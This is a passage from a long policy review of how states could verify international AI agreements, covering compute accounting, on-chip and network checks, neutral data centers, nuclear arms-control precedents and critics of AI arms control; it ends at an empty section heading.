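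| Baker layer | Accuracy (1.A) | Properties (1.B) | Known clusters (2.A) | Hidden clusters (2.B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Chips sign a certificate for each job | Chips run or certify the tests | Chips keep count of their certificates | Chips refuse forbidden work |
| Network taps | Compare data traffic with the declared job | Test on separate trusted chips | Look for traffic that no declared job explains | Tamper-proof servers refuse forbidden work |
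| Analog sensors | Re-run samples of the declared job | Test on separate trusted chips | Compute accounting | Track chips from factory to destruction |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Same | Same | Same |
| Interviews | Staff give violations away | Same | Same | Same |
| National intelligence | Agencies find evidence | Same | Same | Same |

The on-chip layer gives the most direct view of what a chip is doing. It starts with secure boot, which allows a chip to run only approved system software. That software signs a certificate recording which code and data produced each result. Because the chip also counts its certificates, the Prover can't delete one unnoticed. To counter hidden clusters, a chip could slow down or stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue. However, the Verifier has to trust hardware that the Prover operates and may have designed. Baker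 and colleagues expect current chips to have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and analog sensors are separate devices, so their designers can make them simple and secure, and operators can add versions of them to chips they already own. A tap copies only a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, because a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Tapping every link between individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data center. Researchers have not yet worked out how to reconstruct from the traffic exactly which program was running. Analog sensors record measurements such as power draw and temperature, which go into the compute accounts.

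The other three layers rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on its 2023 model GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's first Gemini paper credits 1,254. A whistleblower program could send employees to regular private meetings in a building secured by the Verifier. If all the meetings are the same length, the employer can't tell who reported something. An interviewer can learn from people who don't intend to reveal anything, because invented stories tend to contradict each other. Intelligence agencies can work without the Prover's consent. These layers are the closest to being ready, but a small, loyal team could defeat them, and automation is reducing the number of people a large AI project needs.

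Baker and colleagues include satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements, and judge that a cheater could get around them even if the Verifier used them well. In principle, each of the six layers could verify an agreement by itself, though researchers disagree about whether any of them could do so in practice. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could circumvent the three technical layers until much more research is done.

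### The weak link

A cheater has to get past only one subgoal. Suppose a Verifier would detect a false declaration with probability 0.9, a forbidden property with probability 0.8, an undeclared use of a known cluster with probability 0.95 and a hidden cluster with probability 0.4. A cheater who knows this will build a hidden cluster and face a 0.4 chance of detection. Baker and colleagues call the subgoal with the lowest probability of detection the weak link. That probability is roughly the probability that the whole arrangement detects cheating, so raising the 0.95 to 0.99 would not help.

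Adding a second, independent Baker layer that detects hidden clusters with probability 0.5 raises the chance of detection to 0.7. The cheater escapes only if both layers fail, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

A third independent layer with a 0.5 chance of detection at the same subgoal would raise the combined chance there to 0.85. If the extra layers covered only hidden clusters, the cheater would switch to a forbidden property, where the chance of detection is still 0.8. Every Baker layer covers every subgoal, so adding one also raises the chance of detection at the next weakest subgoal.

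The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which they often won't. Suppose the two layers are whistleblowers and interviews, and there is a 40% chance that the cheater has a small, loyal team that defeats both. If the overall detection rates are still 0.4 for whistleblowers and 0.5 for interviews, whistleblowers must fail in a third of the remaining cases and interviews in a sixth. If those failures are independent, both layers fail with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/6, or about 0.43. Adding interviews then raises detection from 0.4 to 0.57, rather than to 0.7. If whistleblowers failed in every case where interviews did, detection would be 0.5, the same as with interviews alone.

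The three technical layers could also fail together, because all of them need secure hardware and software, and a flaw in a shared component could break more than one. For example, network taps and analog sensors may use the same trusted computers to test models. The on-chip defense against hidden clusters works only after someone has found the chip factories, and perhaps the older chips that lack the feature, which would probably require informants and satellites. One layer can also interfere with another. Confidential Computing, a feature that would let on-chip tests run without leaking secrets, also encrypts the data between chips, so a network tap can't read it unless someone shares the key.

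But layers can also strengthen each other. Getting around a chip's security might require people to find a flaw, open the hardware or alter a design at the factory, and any of them might talk to a whistleblower program or an intelligence agency. The calculation that treats the layers as independent would then understate how much the second layer helps.

Small violations can escape the weak-link rule. Suppose a forbidden run needs 2,900 H100s, and the Verifier's checks on known and hidden clusters can each detect only 2,000 or more. The cheater can train a single model across 1,450 undeclared chips at declared sites and 1,450 at a hidden one without either check detecting it. Baker and colleagues propose building in a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the agreement. Each check would then have to detect 1,450 or more chips, so any chips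 that escaped both checks would total fewer than 2,900. If the cheater could split the run three ways, the Verifier would have to set each subgoal's threshold at a third of the agreement's.

Splitting can help a cheater even when there is no sharp threshold. If each half has an independent 0.2 chance of detection, the chance that the Verifier notices at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, slightly below the original 0.4. If each half has a 0.3 chance, the total is 0.51, so splitting makes detection more likely. The cheater also has to consider money and time, since a hidden data center may be the violation least likely to be noticed but still be too expensive or slow to build.

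### Why compute, and how much of it

A Verifier could in theory account for an ingredient of AI other than computing power. Baker and colleagues compare the candidates by how specific they are to large-scale AI and how much physical space they take up. A Verifier can track a resource that is specific to AI without looking into a lot of unrelated activity, and a bulky resource is harder to hide. AI chips do fairly well on both criteria.

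Electricity requires power plants, which are hard to hide, but almost everyone uses it. Accounting for all of it would mean checking how every steelworks uses its supply, and tracing power from a plant to each of its users can be difficult. Many leading algorithms are specific to large-scale AI, but they are easy to hide because they fit on a memory stick. Training data is just as easy to hide, and smaller projects use similar datasets. Skilled researchers are harder to hide than files, but they also work on other things, and new people can learn the skills. Tracking water use could miss some data centers because they use very little.

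The framework covers only large amounts of compute, which Baker and colleagues define as the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Accounting for smaller amounts would be more intrusive. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100s, so a Verifier who wanted to account for tens of AI chips would have to know whether anyone was collecting gaming cards too. Small violations are also harder to detect, because sampling and power measurements can't reliably distinguish them from noise. Baker and colleagues avoid an exact figure because a slightly smaller cluster can do the same job in slightly more time.

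A run that uses 2,900 H100s for 100 days falls just within this scope. The training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is ten times lower, so 290 H100s could reach it in the same time. Baker and colleagues don't claim that their framework would catch violations that small, or dangerous uses of a powerful model on a few chips.

The limit will also become harder to defend as the same capability needs less hardware. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent a capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defenses. If those preparations take too long, states could slow the growth of computing power by restricting the manufacture and purchase of AI chips, which Baker and colleagues describe as costly.

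## Schemes organized by the agreement or goal

A treaty that caps training runs needs different checks from a deal in which one country gives another AI chips, even if both involve identical chips. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the agreement determines which of four subgoals a Verifier has to meet. Other researchers start from the agreement or the goal behind it, then work out the checks.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) contains the longest treatment organized by agreement or goal. The report comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, and has 27 authors, who need not agree with every claim in it. One of them, Aaron Scher, also co-wrote the MIRI catalog and the draft treaty.

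### Five families of agreement

Harack and colleagues consider only agreements whose breach would leave evidence that another state could, in theory, find. This rules out promises about beliefs or intentions. They also leave out promises that a state keeps in plain view, such as making a payment or publishing a model. Checking delivered chips for tampering still counts as verification, because the sender could have secretly altered them to work against the buyer.

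They sort the remaining agreements into five families by what each would require of a Verifier, and rate one or two examples from each.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
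| Pool resources | Work together toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The ratings date from July 2025 and are approximate. They draw on a literature review and informal conversations across several disciplines. The last column assumes that governments make the effort.

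Transfers are hardest to verify after delivery. A state that sends 5,000 chips to another country's hospitals does not know what the chips will be running in three years. Suppliers of civilian nuclear technology had the same worry, and IAEA safeguards gave them some assurance that buyers would not use it for weapons. Harack and colleagues expect five years of technical work to reduce this problem only a little. The "political limits" in the table mean that the sender has to find the remaining risk of misuse tolerable.

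Pooling is easier to verify because the members of a joint institution can normally see what it does with their money and equipment. The European Coal and Steel Community worked this way in industries that were very important to its members' security. But the "yes" rating fits badly for one variant on the list, an agreement to pursue the most dangerous kinds of AI only in a single joint project. Members could easily monitor the project itself, but the agreement also bans the same work everywhere else, and checking a ban is a regulation problem.

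Regulation and emergency preparation are both hard to verify because a state has to show what its computers did or didn't do without revealing its secrets. The two regulation examples also have very different prospects for verification, so knowing an agreement's family doesn't help a negotiator much in judging whether it can be verified.

### Planning for the hard case

Harack and colleagues make four assumptions, each of which makes verification harder:

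1. Developers can train a large model across many data centers with little loss of efficiency.
2. Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
3. Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
4. Future treaties may need detailed rules even for that secret work.

Under the first assumption, training can be spread out, so the Verifier has to examine small data centers too and be able to tell whether jobs at different sites and times belong to the same model. The Verifier also loses a useful clue. If large models had to be trained in one place, an enormous new data center would strongly suggest an enormous model, because few other reasons would justify the extra cost of building at that scale.

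The Verifier doesn't have to examine every small job. If a developer splits a forbidden run into 1,000 small jobs and the Verifier randomly tests 3 in every 1,000 small jobs, the chance of testing at least one job from the forbidden run is 1 − 0.997<sup>1000</sup>, or about 95%. If the developer splits the run into 100 larger jobs instead, the chance is only 26%, so larger jobs need to be tested more often. Sampling helps only if a test on one job can reveal that it belongs to a larger run.

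Because of the second assumption, Harack and colleagues want methods that could eventually extend to fairly small models produced in large numbers, well below the scale that Baker and colleagues cover.

The last two assumptions involve the "transparency-security tradeoff", meaning that the openness that proves compliance can also make a state less secure. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. An army that depends on AI may similarly refuse to reveal where its chips are. Inspectors inside a data center are less of a threat because they can see racks and cables but almost nothing of what the chips are computing. However, this also limits what they can verify, and there are millions of chips to inspect.

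A plan that works under these assumptions should also work if they turn out to be too pessimistic. But it may require more than many agreements need. For example, a deal that covered only commercial models could omit protections designed for military secrets.

### Components and stages

The report's second classification covers the components of a verification system: personnel, digital systems, electrical infrastructure, socio-technical systems and enclosures. Not all of these are verification targets. Staff are a target when an agreement restricts what they can work on, but they can also be part of a verification mechanism, as informants or inspectors. Harack and colleagues would not rely on personnel alone for an important agreement. Digital systems include the chips, the networking equipment and the cryptography that lets machines certify data.

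Information about the electricity grid could expose an undeclared data center, but the grid is also a military target. The Prover could feed its grid plans, and the Verifier its satellite estimates, into a secure computer that reports only whether they conflict. Even then, the Verifier might design its estimates so that the answers reveal where the large power loads are, and the Prover might learn what the satellites can detect.

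Socio-technical systems include an institution's internal records, such as a regulator's incident reports. A state can open these records to outsiders, but it will struggle to prove that it doesn't keep a second set.

An enclosure is a secure boundary around hardware. It might surround one chip, a pod of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, or a whole building. One unusual proposal is a data center in a shipping container, for armies that won't disclose where their data centers are. Both states would inspect the container at a shared facility and seal it, and the owner could then hide it anywhere. Sensors inside would keep reporting over the owner's network that nobody had opened it. If the reports stopped for too long, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

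Harack and colleagues call this idea highly speculative and describe an attack on it. The Verifier could create a strong signal, such as a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, and work out the container's position from when its sensors detect it. Repairs would also be slow, since replacing a broken chip could mean another trip to the shared facility.

Negotiators also have to choose which stage of AI development to govern: training, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behavior) or inference. The report favors early stages, partly because of an argument from research on war and bargaining that states can more easily make stable agreements about the sources of power, such as coal and steel, than about weapons such as tanks. For AI, those sources are chips and the creation of models. Nobody knows yet how much military power AI will confer, and rules about how states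 produce AI should remain useful across a wider range of outcomes than rules about particular uses.

But early rules can't distinguish between uses of the same skill. A request to find flaws in a piece of software can look the same whether the person asking wants to fix them or exploit them. If a treaty allows the first and forbids the second, someone has to check how people use the model. Governing several stages also gives a Verifier more than one chance to notice a violation. If the rules forbid certain training data, for example, the Verifier can later test for skills that the model could have learned only from that data.

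The method of enforcement also changes what needs checking. If chips run at full speed only with a current license, much of the checking happens before a computation starts. If the parties rely on penalties instead, they have to find out afterwards what the chips did, and agree on how soon to check. A Verifier wants to check quickly, so that a cheater gains little time, while a Prover may prefer to wait until its data is less sensitive.

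### Checking a computation without seeing it

The report's main design is for rules about computations in data centers, the row of the table that moves from "no" to "yes". For example, two states might agree that nobody will train a model on certain data about dangerous viruses. One state, the Prover, wants to train a new model while keeping its code, data and weights secret. The other, the Verifier, wants to know whether any of the forbidden data was used in the training.

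The design depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data, usually a hash like those in Shavit's proposal, and here it covers code and training data as well as model weights. The check would work roughly like this:

1. Inspectors from both states examine the Prover's data center and confirm which hardware is there and how it is connected. Cameras and other sensors then watch for tampering. Inspectors return when the Prover replaces equipment, when the Verifier demands a visit, and at random.
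2. The parties secure the site's digital perimeter, so that no data can enter or leave unnoticed.
3. The Prover trains its model. Hardware that the Verifier trusts produces commitments to the code, the training data and the resulting weights, and sends them to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the data itself.
4. Later, the Prover sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data center, which both states have inspected and helped to secure. Computers there recalculate the commitments and compare them with the earlier ones.
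5. If they match, the computers run the Verifier's tests on the real data. Both states see the result, and the neutral data center deletes the Prover's data.

The Verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A Prover that knew the exact questions could also train a model to pass them without serving the rule's purpose. So both states can inspect the machinery that runs the tests, but the Prover doesn't see everything in the tests.

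If the Prover did use the forbidden virus data, it could send a clean dataset to the neutral center, but the commitments wouldn't match. To keep the virus data out of the commitments, it would have to get that data past the perimeter and the recording hardware. Or it could train the model at a site the Verifier doesn't know about. Of the Baker subgoals, the design covers accuracy, properties and known clusters, but not hidden clusters. For hidden clusters, the parties would still need supply-chain tracking, grid data and intelligence agencies.

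There are two proposed ways to produce the commitments. One uses confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. Some of the newest AI chips already support it. The other puts the recording hardware in the network, so it can work with older chips. Networking hardware and commitments are both mature technologies, but nobody has worked out how much it would cost or how long it would take to combine them at this scale. The network version would probably record only what enters and leaves each pod, not the traffic between the chips inside. The parties could use both versions, so that a cheater would have to defeat two separate systems.

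An optional addition would lock the finished model with two encryption keys, one from each state. The Prover could not use the model until the Verifier had run the tests and released its key. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have a strong reason to answer the Verifier's questions quickly. But the lock would also let a rival delay the product, which seems a lot to ask of either the United States or China.

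The design only works for rules that a computer can test on digital data, so rules that require human judgment need an extra procedure. Models that use the internet while they work are also a problem, because they can send or receive information outside the part of the system that the Verifier can check. Harack and colleagues think this may be impossible to solve. A Prover might also smuggle data out through the last digits of numbers that look like noise.

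No existing system does all of this. Harack describes the closest practical evidence, a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, without revealing that data to one another. The demonstration shows that the basic exchange works between organizations that want it to, but not that it would survive an attack by a major power's intelligence service. Harack warns against relying on current confidential computing in that case. He considers it probably good enough for commercial models, and thinks companies and oversight bodies could use the tested approach at scale now. An agreement that left out state secrets could therefore start sooner than the "no" in the table implies.

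### Reporting and hardware in the UN brief

The UN Scientific Advisory Board published its brief in June 2025, a month before the Oxford report. Harack, Trager, Baker and Scher took part in the expert discussion behind it, so the overlap between the brief and their own schemes does not independently support either.

The much shorter brief describes two overall arrangements that suit different political situations, in addition to its four routes to verification. It doesn't sort agreements into families.

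In compute-based reporting, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider checks that the developer has given notice before providing access. The rule would apply only to large training runs at first, and could grow into a licensing system in which only registered developers can rent large amounts of compute. The UN board compares this with requirements that airlines check passenger lists and banks check customers' identities. It considers the arrangement technically feasible and leaves the political obstacles aside.

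The arrangement works best when the supplier is independent of the developer. Some of the largest developers own their data centers, so they would be confirming their own notices. In an agreement between rival states, a government that wanted to cheat could also tell its cloud companies to approve an undeclared run.

Hardware-enabled verification is meant for cases where the parties can't find an auditor whom they all trust. The UN board lists four technical options that might reduce the risk to state secrets:

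- Confidential computing can run a test that both parties have reviewed, but probably won't keep out every state.
- Devices added to existing hardware can measure power use and communication between chips.
- Future chips might be able to confirm any property of a computation, or even enforce a rule.
- Neutral data centers, which the parties would build and guard together, could run the most sensitive tests.

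The Oxford design combines the last of these with either the first or a more ambitious form of the second. Until new chips have spread, the UN board expects verification to begin with simpler methods, such as developer reports and cryptographic records that are hard to falsify.

### From a shared goal to a checkable claim

On November 24, 2026, five days after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation and examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". It then discusses three complementary approaches to verifying those claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The names suggest that the approaches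 differ in what the Verifier relies on, which might be people with access, a proof about a computation, or the facilities where the computation runs.

An agreement's goal can be much broader than the claims a Verifier can check. Both governments might want to ensure that no AI system helps a terrorist make a biological weapon. Nobody can check that directly, because it concerns every system and every future user. A Verifier could check that a developer didn't train a particular model on a listed set of virus data, or that the model failed a particular set of laboratory questions in March. The target of the first claim is the training data, and the target of the second is the finished model. Both claims could be true without the goal being met, because the model might have learned the same facts from permitted textbooks, or someone might improve it after the test.

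Joint authorship matters here because each country knows best which checks it would refuse. Harack and colleagues list 24 affiliations, none with a Chinese institution, and the MIRI and RAND schemes also come from American organizations. When researchers from both sides write a paper together, they can discover objections before negotiators do. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) had already suggested that verification research may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both that paper and the new one.

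Shih and colleagues also discuss how to advance research and development that both countries trust. A device designed by only one side could contain a hidden way to spy on the other or fake a result. American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War, and Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. They also suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a flaw.

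The paper doesn't commit either government to anything. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

### No single list of targets

A scheme that starts with agreements doesn't provide a single list of things to verify. Harack and colleagues describe their own families as "not intended to be definitive or exhaustive". Without a single list, it is hard to tell whether a scheme has missed something, and work on verification equipment could also be delayed. The United States could verify one important part of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles because work on the necessary equipment had begun years before the signing. Engineers who waited for a finished AI treaty before deciding what to build would start too late.

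Harack and colleagues reply that verification methods make sense only in the context of a particular agreement, because politics determines which methods states can use. The history of two weapons treaties gives this some support, since the difference in the verification states demanded came largely from what they feared and what they were willing to reveal. Governments agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Effective checks would also have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

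The report leaves open a question about partial coverage: if a perfect system covers 80% of a state's chips, how much should the other 20% worry the Verifier? Whether that gap is tolerable could depend on what the agreement restricts. In a country with 10,000 H100s, the 2,000 unseen chips would need about 145 days for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the agreement banned a dangerous use of an existing model, a few of those chips might be enough to violate it on the first day.

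Political choices also depend on technology, because states are unlikely to propose a rule that they think nobody can check. Negotiators therefore need to know what can be checked before they choose an agreement, which is presumably why the report surveys components before it discusses particular agreements in detail.

Its main design also weakens the objection about engineering. The inspected hardware, the commitments and the neutral data center would be much the same whether an agreement limited training runs, banned certain data or required a safety test. The main change would be to the tests run in the neutral center. Harack and colleagues expect that one system could show compliance with global rules, European law and a country's own regulations. Engineers could therefore start on the equipment before diplomats agree on the rules, provided the eventual agreement concerns computations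 in data centers. A state that shares research with a rival would still have to worry about how the rival's scientists use it.

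## Schemes from arms control, and the case against them

Arms-control analysts often start further along the pipeline than the schemes discussed so far. They traditionally ask which weapons a state has, what those weapons can do and whether the state as a whole keeps its promises. Some have asked the same questions about AI, while others have searched the records of older treaties for methods that might work on chips. Critics reply that arms control is the wrong approach because inspectors can't count AI.

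### Inspecting the weapon

An early example is Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that shares its title with Harack's later paper. The target is a machine such as a military drone, and inspectors check the claim that no AI can control a particular function, such as firing. Because a military is unlikely to let inspectors read all of a drone's software, they would examine only the relevant parts, such as the weapons-release system, and trace where its instructions come from. If instructions can come from a part that inspectors may not open, they assume an AI could be sending them. Thomas Reinhold (2022) instead divided the problem by the steps in an AI system's life cycle, treating each as a possible starting point for arms control.

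Mittelsteadt's inspections would suit a promise to keep humans in charge of force, like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. But Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, explain why any agreement on military AI would be difficult. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a treaty that banned it from warfare entirely would be like a nineteenth-century treaty against industrialization. It is also still developing, and governments are bad at predicting how new weapons will work. Before the First World War they outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically legal because the gas came from canisters.

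Verification is difficult mainly because nobody can see software from outside. A weapon that picks its own targets may look just like one that doesn't. Even if inspectors get to read the code, the owner can change it after they leave, which is far quicker than building another missile.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest four ways around this:

- **Intrusive inspections**, combined with devices that report any later change to the software, or with hardware that makes changes impossible. A routine update on the eve of a conflict could then look like a violation.
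- **Limits on visible physical features.** Governments worried about swarms of autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run.
- **Limits on visible behavior**, such as how uncrewed ships act near other vessels. This doesn't work for uses that a rival can't observe, such as AI in nuclear command.
- **Limits on computing hardware**, which would restrict who can train the most capable models.

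The drone ban makes checking easier by forbidding more than anyone is worried about. Several Cold War treaties likewise limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. A FLOP limit on training is a similar compromise, since it also restricts some harmless runs.

### What nuclear inspectors counted

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how states verified three kinds of nuclear agreement. Mauricio Baker later co-wrote the framework with four subgoals. The table summarizes the 2023 paper's findings.

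| Agreement | What verifiers track | Main methods | Known record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises not to acquire nuclear weapons | Uranium and plutonium | Declarations, IAEA inspections, cameras and seals, tips from intelligence agencies | No state diverted a significant quantity from a declared facility, but inspectors missed several secret facilities |
| American and Soviet or Russian arms limits | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Satellites, and in later treaties also declarations and 10 to 28 inspections a year | One accusation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties with extensive verification |
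| Bans on nuclear tests | Explosions | About 300 sensor stations around the world, plus states' own sensors | The network detected all six known North Korean tests |

For each kind of agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. Baker acknowledges that this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because few states have tried to cheat these systems. The IAEA's strongest arrangement, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country. Only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons program while the protocol was in force there. Inspectors found signs of undeclared activity, but Iran's limited cooperation kept them from learning the details.

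The strongest systems also came after weaker ones, some of which had failed. The IAEA's older agreements were designed to check declared facilities. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret ones while under such agreements, and the IAEA's routine checks missed them. Iraq came close to a bomb, partly through work in buildings next to those inspectors visited. Outsiders discovered the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol. A first AI agreement would have no earlier version to learn from, so the IAEA's early record is probably the fairer comparison.

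Accounting is the part of arms control that carries over best to chips. Like chips, uranium has civilian uses, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Inspectors therefore track where all the declared material is. They measure many containers roughly to catch large thefts from a few, and measure a random sample precisely to catch small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion.

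Baker describes how a similar system could work for chips. Every chip would have a hard-to-copy identifier. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random from a data center's declaration, and the operator would have to produce those chips. Baker also includes cameras and factory monitors, as the draft treaty later did. The design has at least five layers of defense against large undeclared stocks of chips and three against tampering with declared ones. Baker offers it as evidence that such a system is possible, not as a policy proposal. Chips have one advantage over uranium, since far fewer places can make the most advanced ones.

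Other parts of nuclear verification don't apply to AI. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, so an inspector can wipe a cloth over a surface and find traces of undeclared work, but chips leave nothing comparable. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to find out what a computer was doing. Their experience therefore supports counting and locating chips, but provides very little evidence about checking workloads.

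Baker's optimism depends on researchers developing secure, private and affordable ways to check what chips do, and on governments setting up a modest verification system early that is flexible enough to expand later. The report also estimates that inspecting AI data centers would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. But it dates from 2023, and the industry has since built far more data centers.

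### Judging a whole state

The IAEA assesses individual nuclear facilities and, about once a year, also draws a conclusion about each state's nuclear program as a whole, in a process called state evaluation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools used in that process and looks for an AI counterpart to each. It takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

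State evaluation uses three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and tips from other states. Comparing the streams can reveal problems that none of them shows alone. Suppose a country declares 50,000 AI chips and inspectors find 50,000. If one of its companies then publishes a paper about a training run that would have needed 80,000, the declaration may be correct about the chips it lists, but it must be incomplete unless the company rented chips abroad.

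Krawec works out three of the tools in detail and rates how feasible an AI version would be:

- **A database of public information: high.** The IAEA's version collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- **Voluntary reporting: medium.** Leading developers already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add details such as incidents and the results of safety tests.
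- **Hardware inventories: low.** Data centers would submit confidential lists of their chips and other equipment, but only an authority with the power to demand such lists could make this work.

The ratings are roughly the reverse of what a Verifier facing a determined cheater would want. A public database is easy to create because it needs nobody's consent, but a state with something to hide will try to keep it out of the news and voluntary reports. Any chip accounting depends on the inventory, which is rated low mostly because no authority can require it, and a treaty could create such an authority. The ratings are therefore a better guide to what researchers can do now than to what an agreement could include.

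### Inspections or continuous monitoring

Baker studied a few treaties closely, while researchers using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have looked for patterns across several dozen. Two analyses came out of a short research sprint in April 2026.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. International organizations carried out inspections in 47.4% of cases in treaties among many states, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. These organizations also used remote monitoring, such as permanently installed cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses that protected satellites and other national technical means from interference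 were in two-party treaties.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from this that a global AI treaty should rely first on continuous monitoring. A new organization would track electricity data, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start automatically, because states have rarely been willing to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. The organization would have trouble hiring, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It would also have to keep revising its procedures, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

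The numbers support this conclusion only in part. They show which treaties used remote monitoring, but don't measure whether it caught more cheating. Some of the groups are also tiny. There are only 99 mechanisms in total, so 4.9% of the two-party ones is at most four. An agreement between the United States and China would be a two-party treaty, and those have historically relied on mutual inspections and satellites, with much less remote monitoring.

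The second analysis, by Miars, Riley and colleagues in *Trust but Quantify*, examines whether governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. It scores 31 agreements on six variables: the number of mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, how independent they are, whether inspections happen automatically, provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. Users can change the weight of each variable, which changes how the treaties rank. The strength of a treaty's verification therefore depends partly on a judgment about which kinds of checking matter. An AI treaty with excellent sensors and no inspectors could rank near the top or well below it, depending on the weights.

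Lamberth and Scharre's point about software supports a better argument for continuous monitoring. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it. This worked because missiles have to leave a factory through a gate. Chips do too, so occasional inspections and guarded exits could keep a reasonably accurate count of them. But a data center can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one in minutes, without anything leaving the building. Unless the chips keep records that their owner can't alter, a Verifier who wants to check workloads has to monitor them continuously.

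### The case that AI has nothing to count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole project. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, published the essay in July and also ran it in its journal. According to a note in the essay, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section that contains the main argument, and the authors edited it. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. Their case has several premises:

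- AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory".
- States compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and neither inspections nor ceilings work on any of these.
- Verification requires openness, which is hard to get from any adversary and impossible with proprietary AI models.
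- Compliance would be one-sided. American law would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody obeyed it in China.
- Catching a violator isn't enough. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing that stopped it.

The comparison with missiles strengthens the argument. The United States and the Soviet Union counted missiles because they feared the missiles themselves. The danger from chips depends on their use, and a count of a rival's chips would be the same whether they were running hospital software or designing cyberattacks.

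Dodge and Hochberg also point out that existing controls work badly. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted NVIDIA chips. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States can't keep track of chips that its own companies design, it will probably find it harder to count the ones inside China.

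Some opponents of an AI treaty want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. They argue that a treaty would be worse than none, because it would slow the leader down and help the technology spread. They cite the precedent of Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programs.

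### How far the chip count answers it

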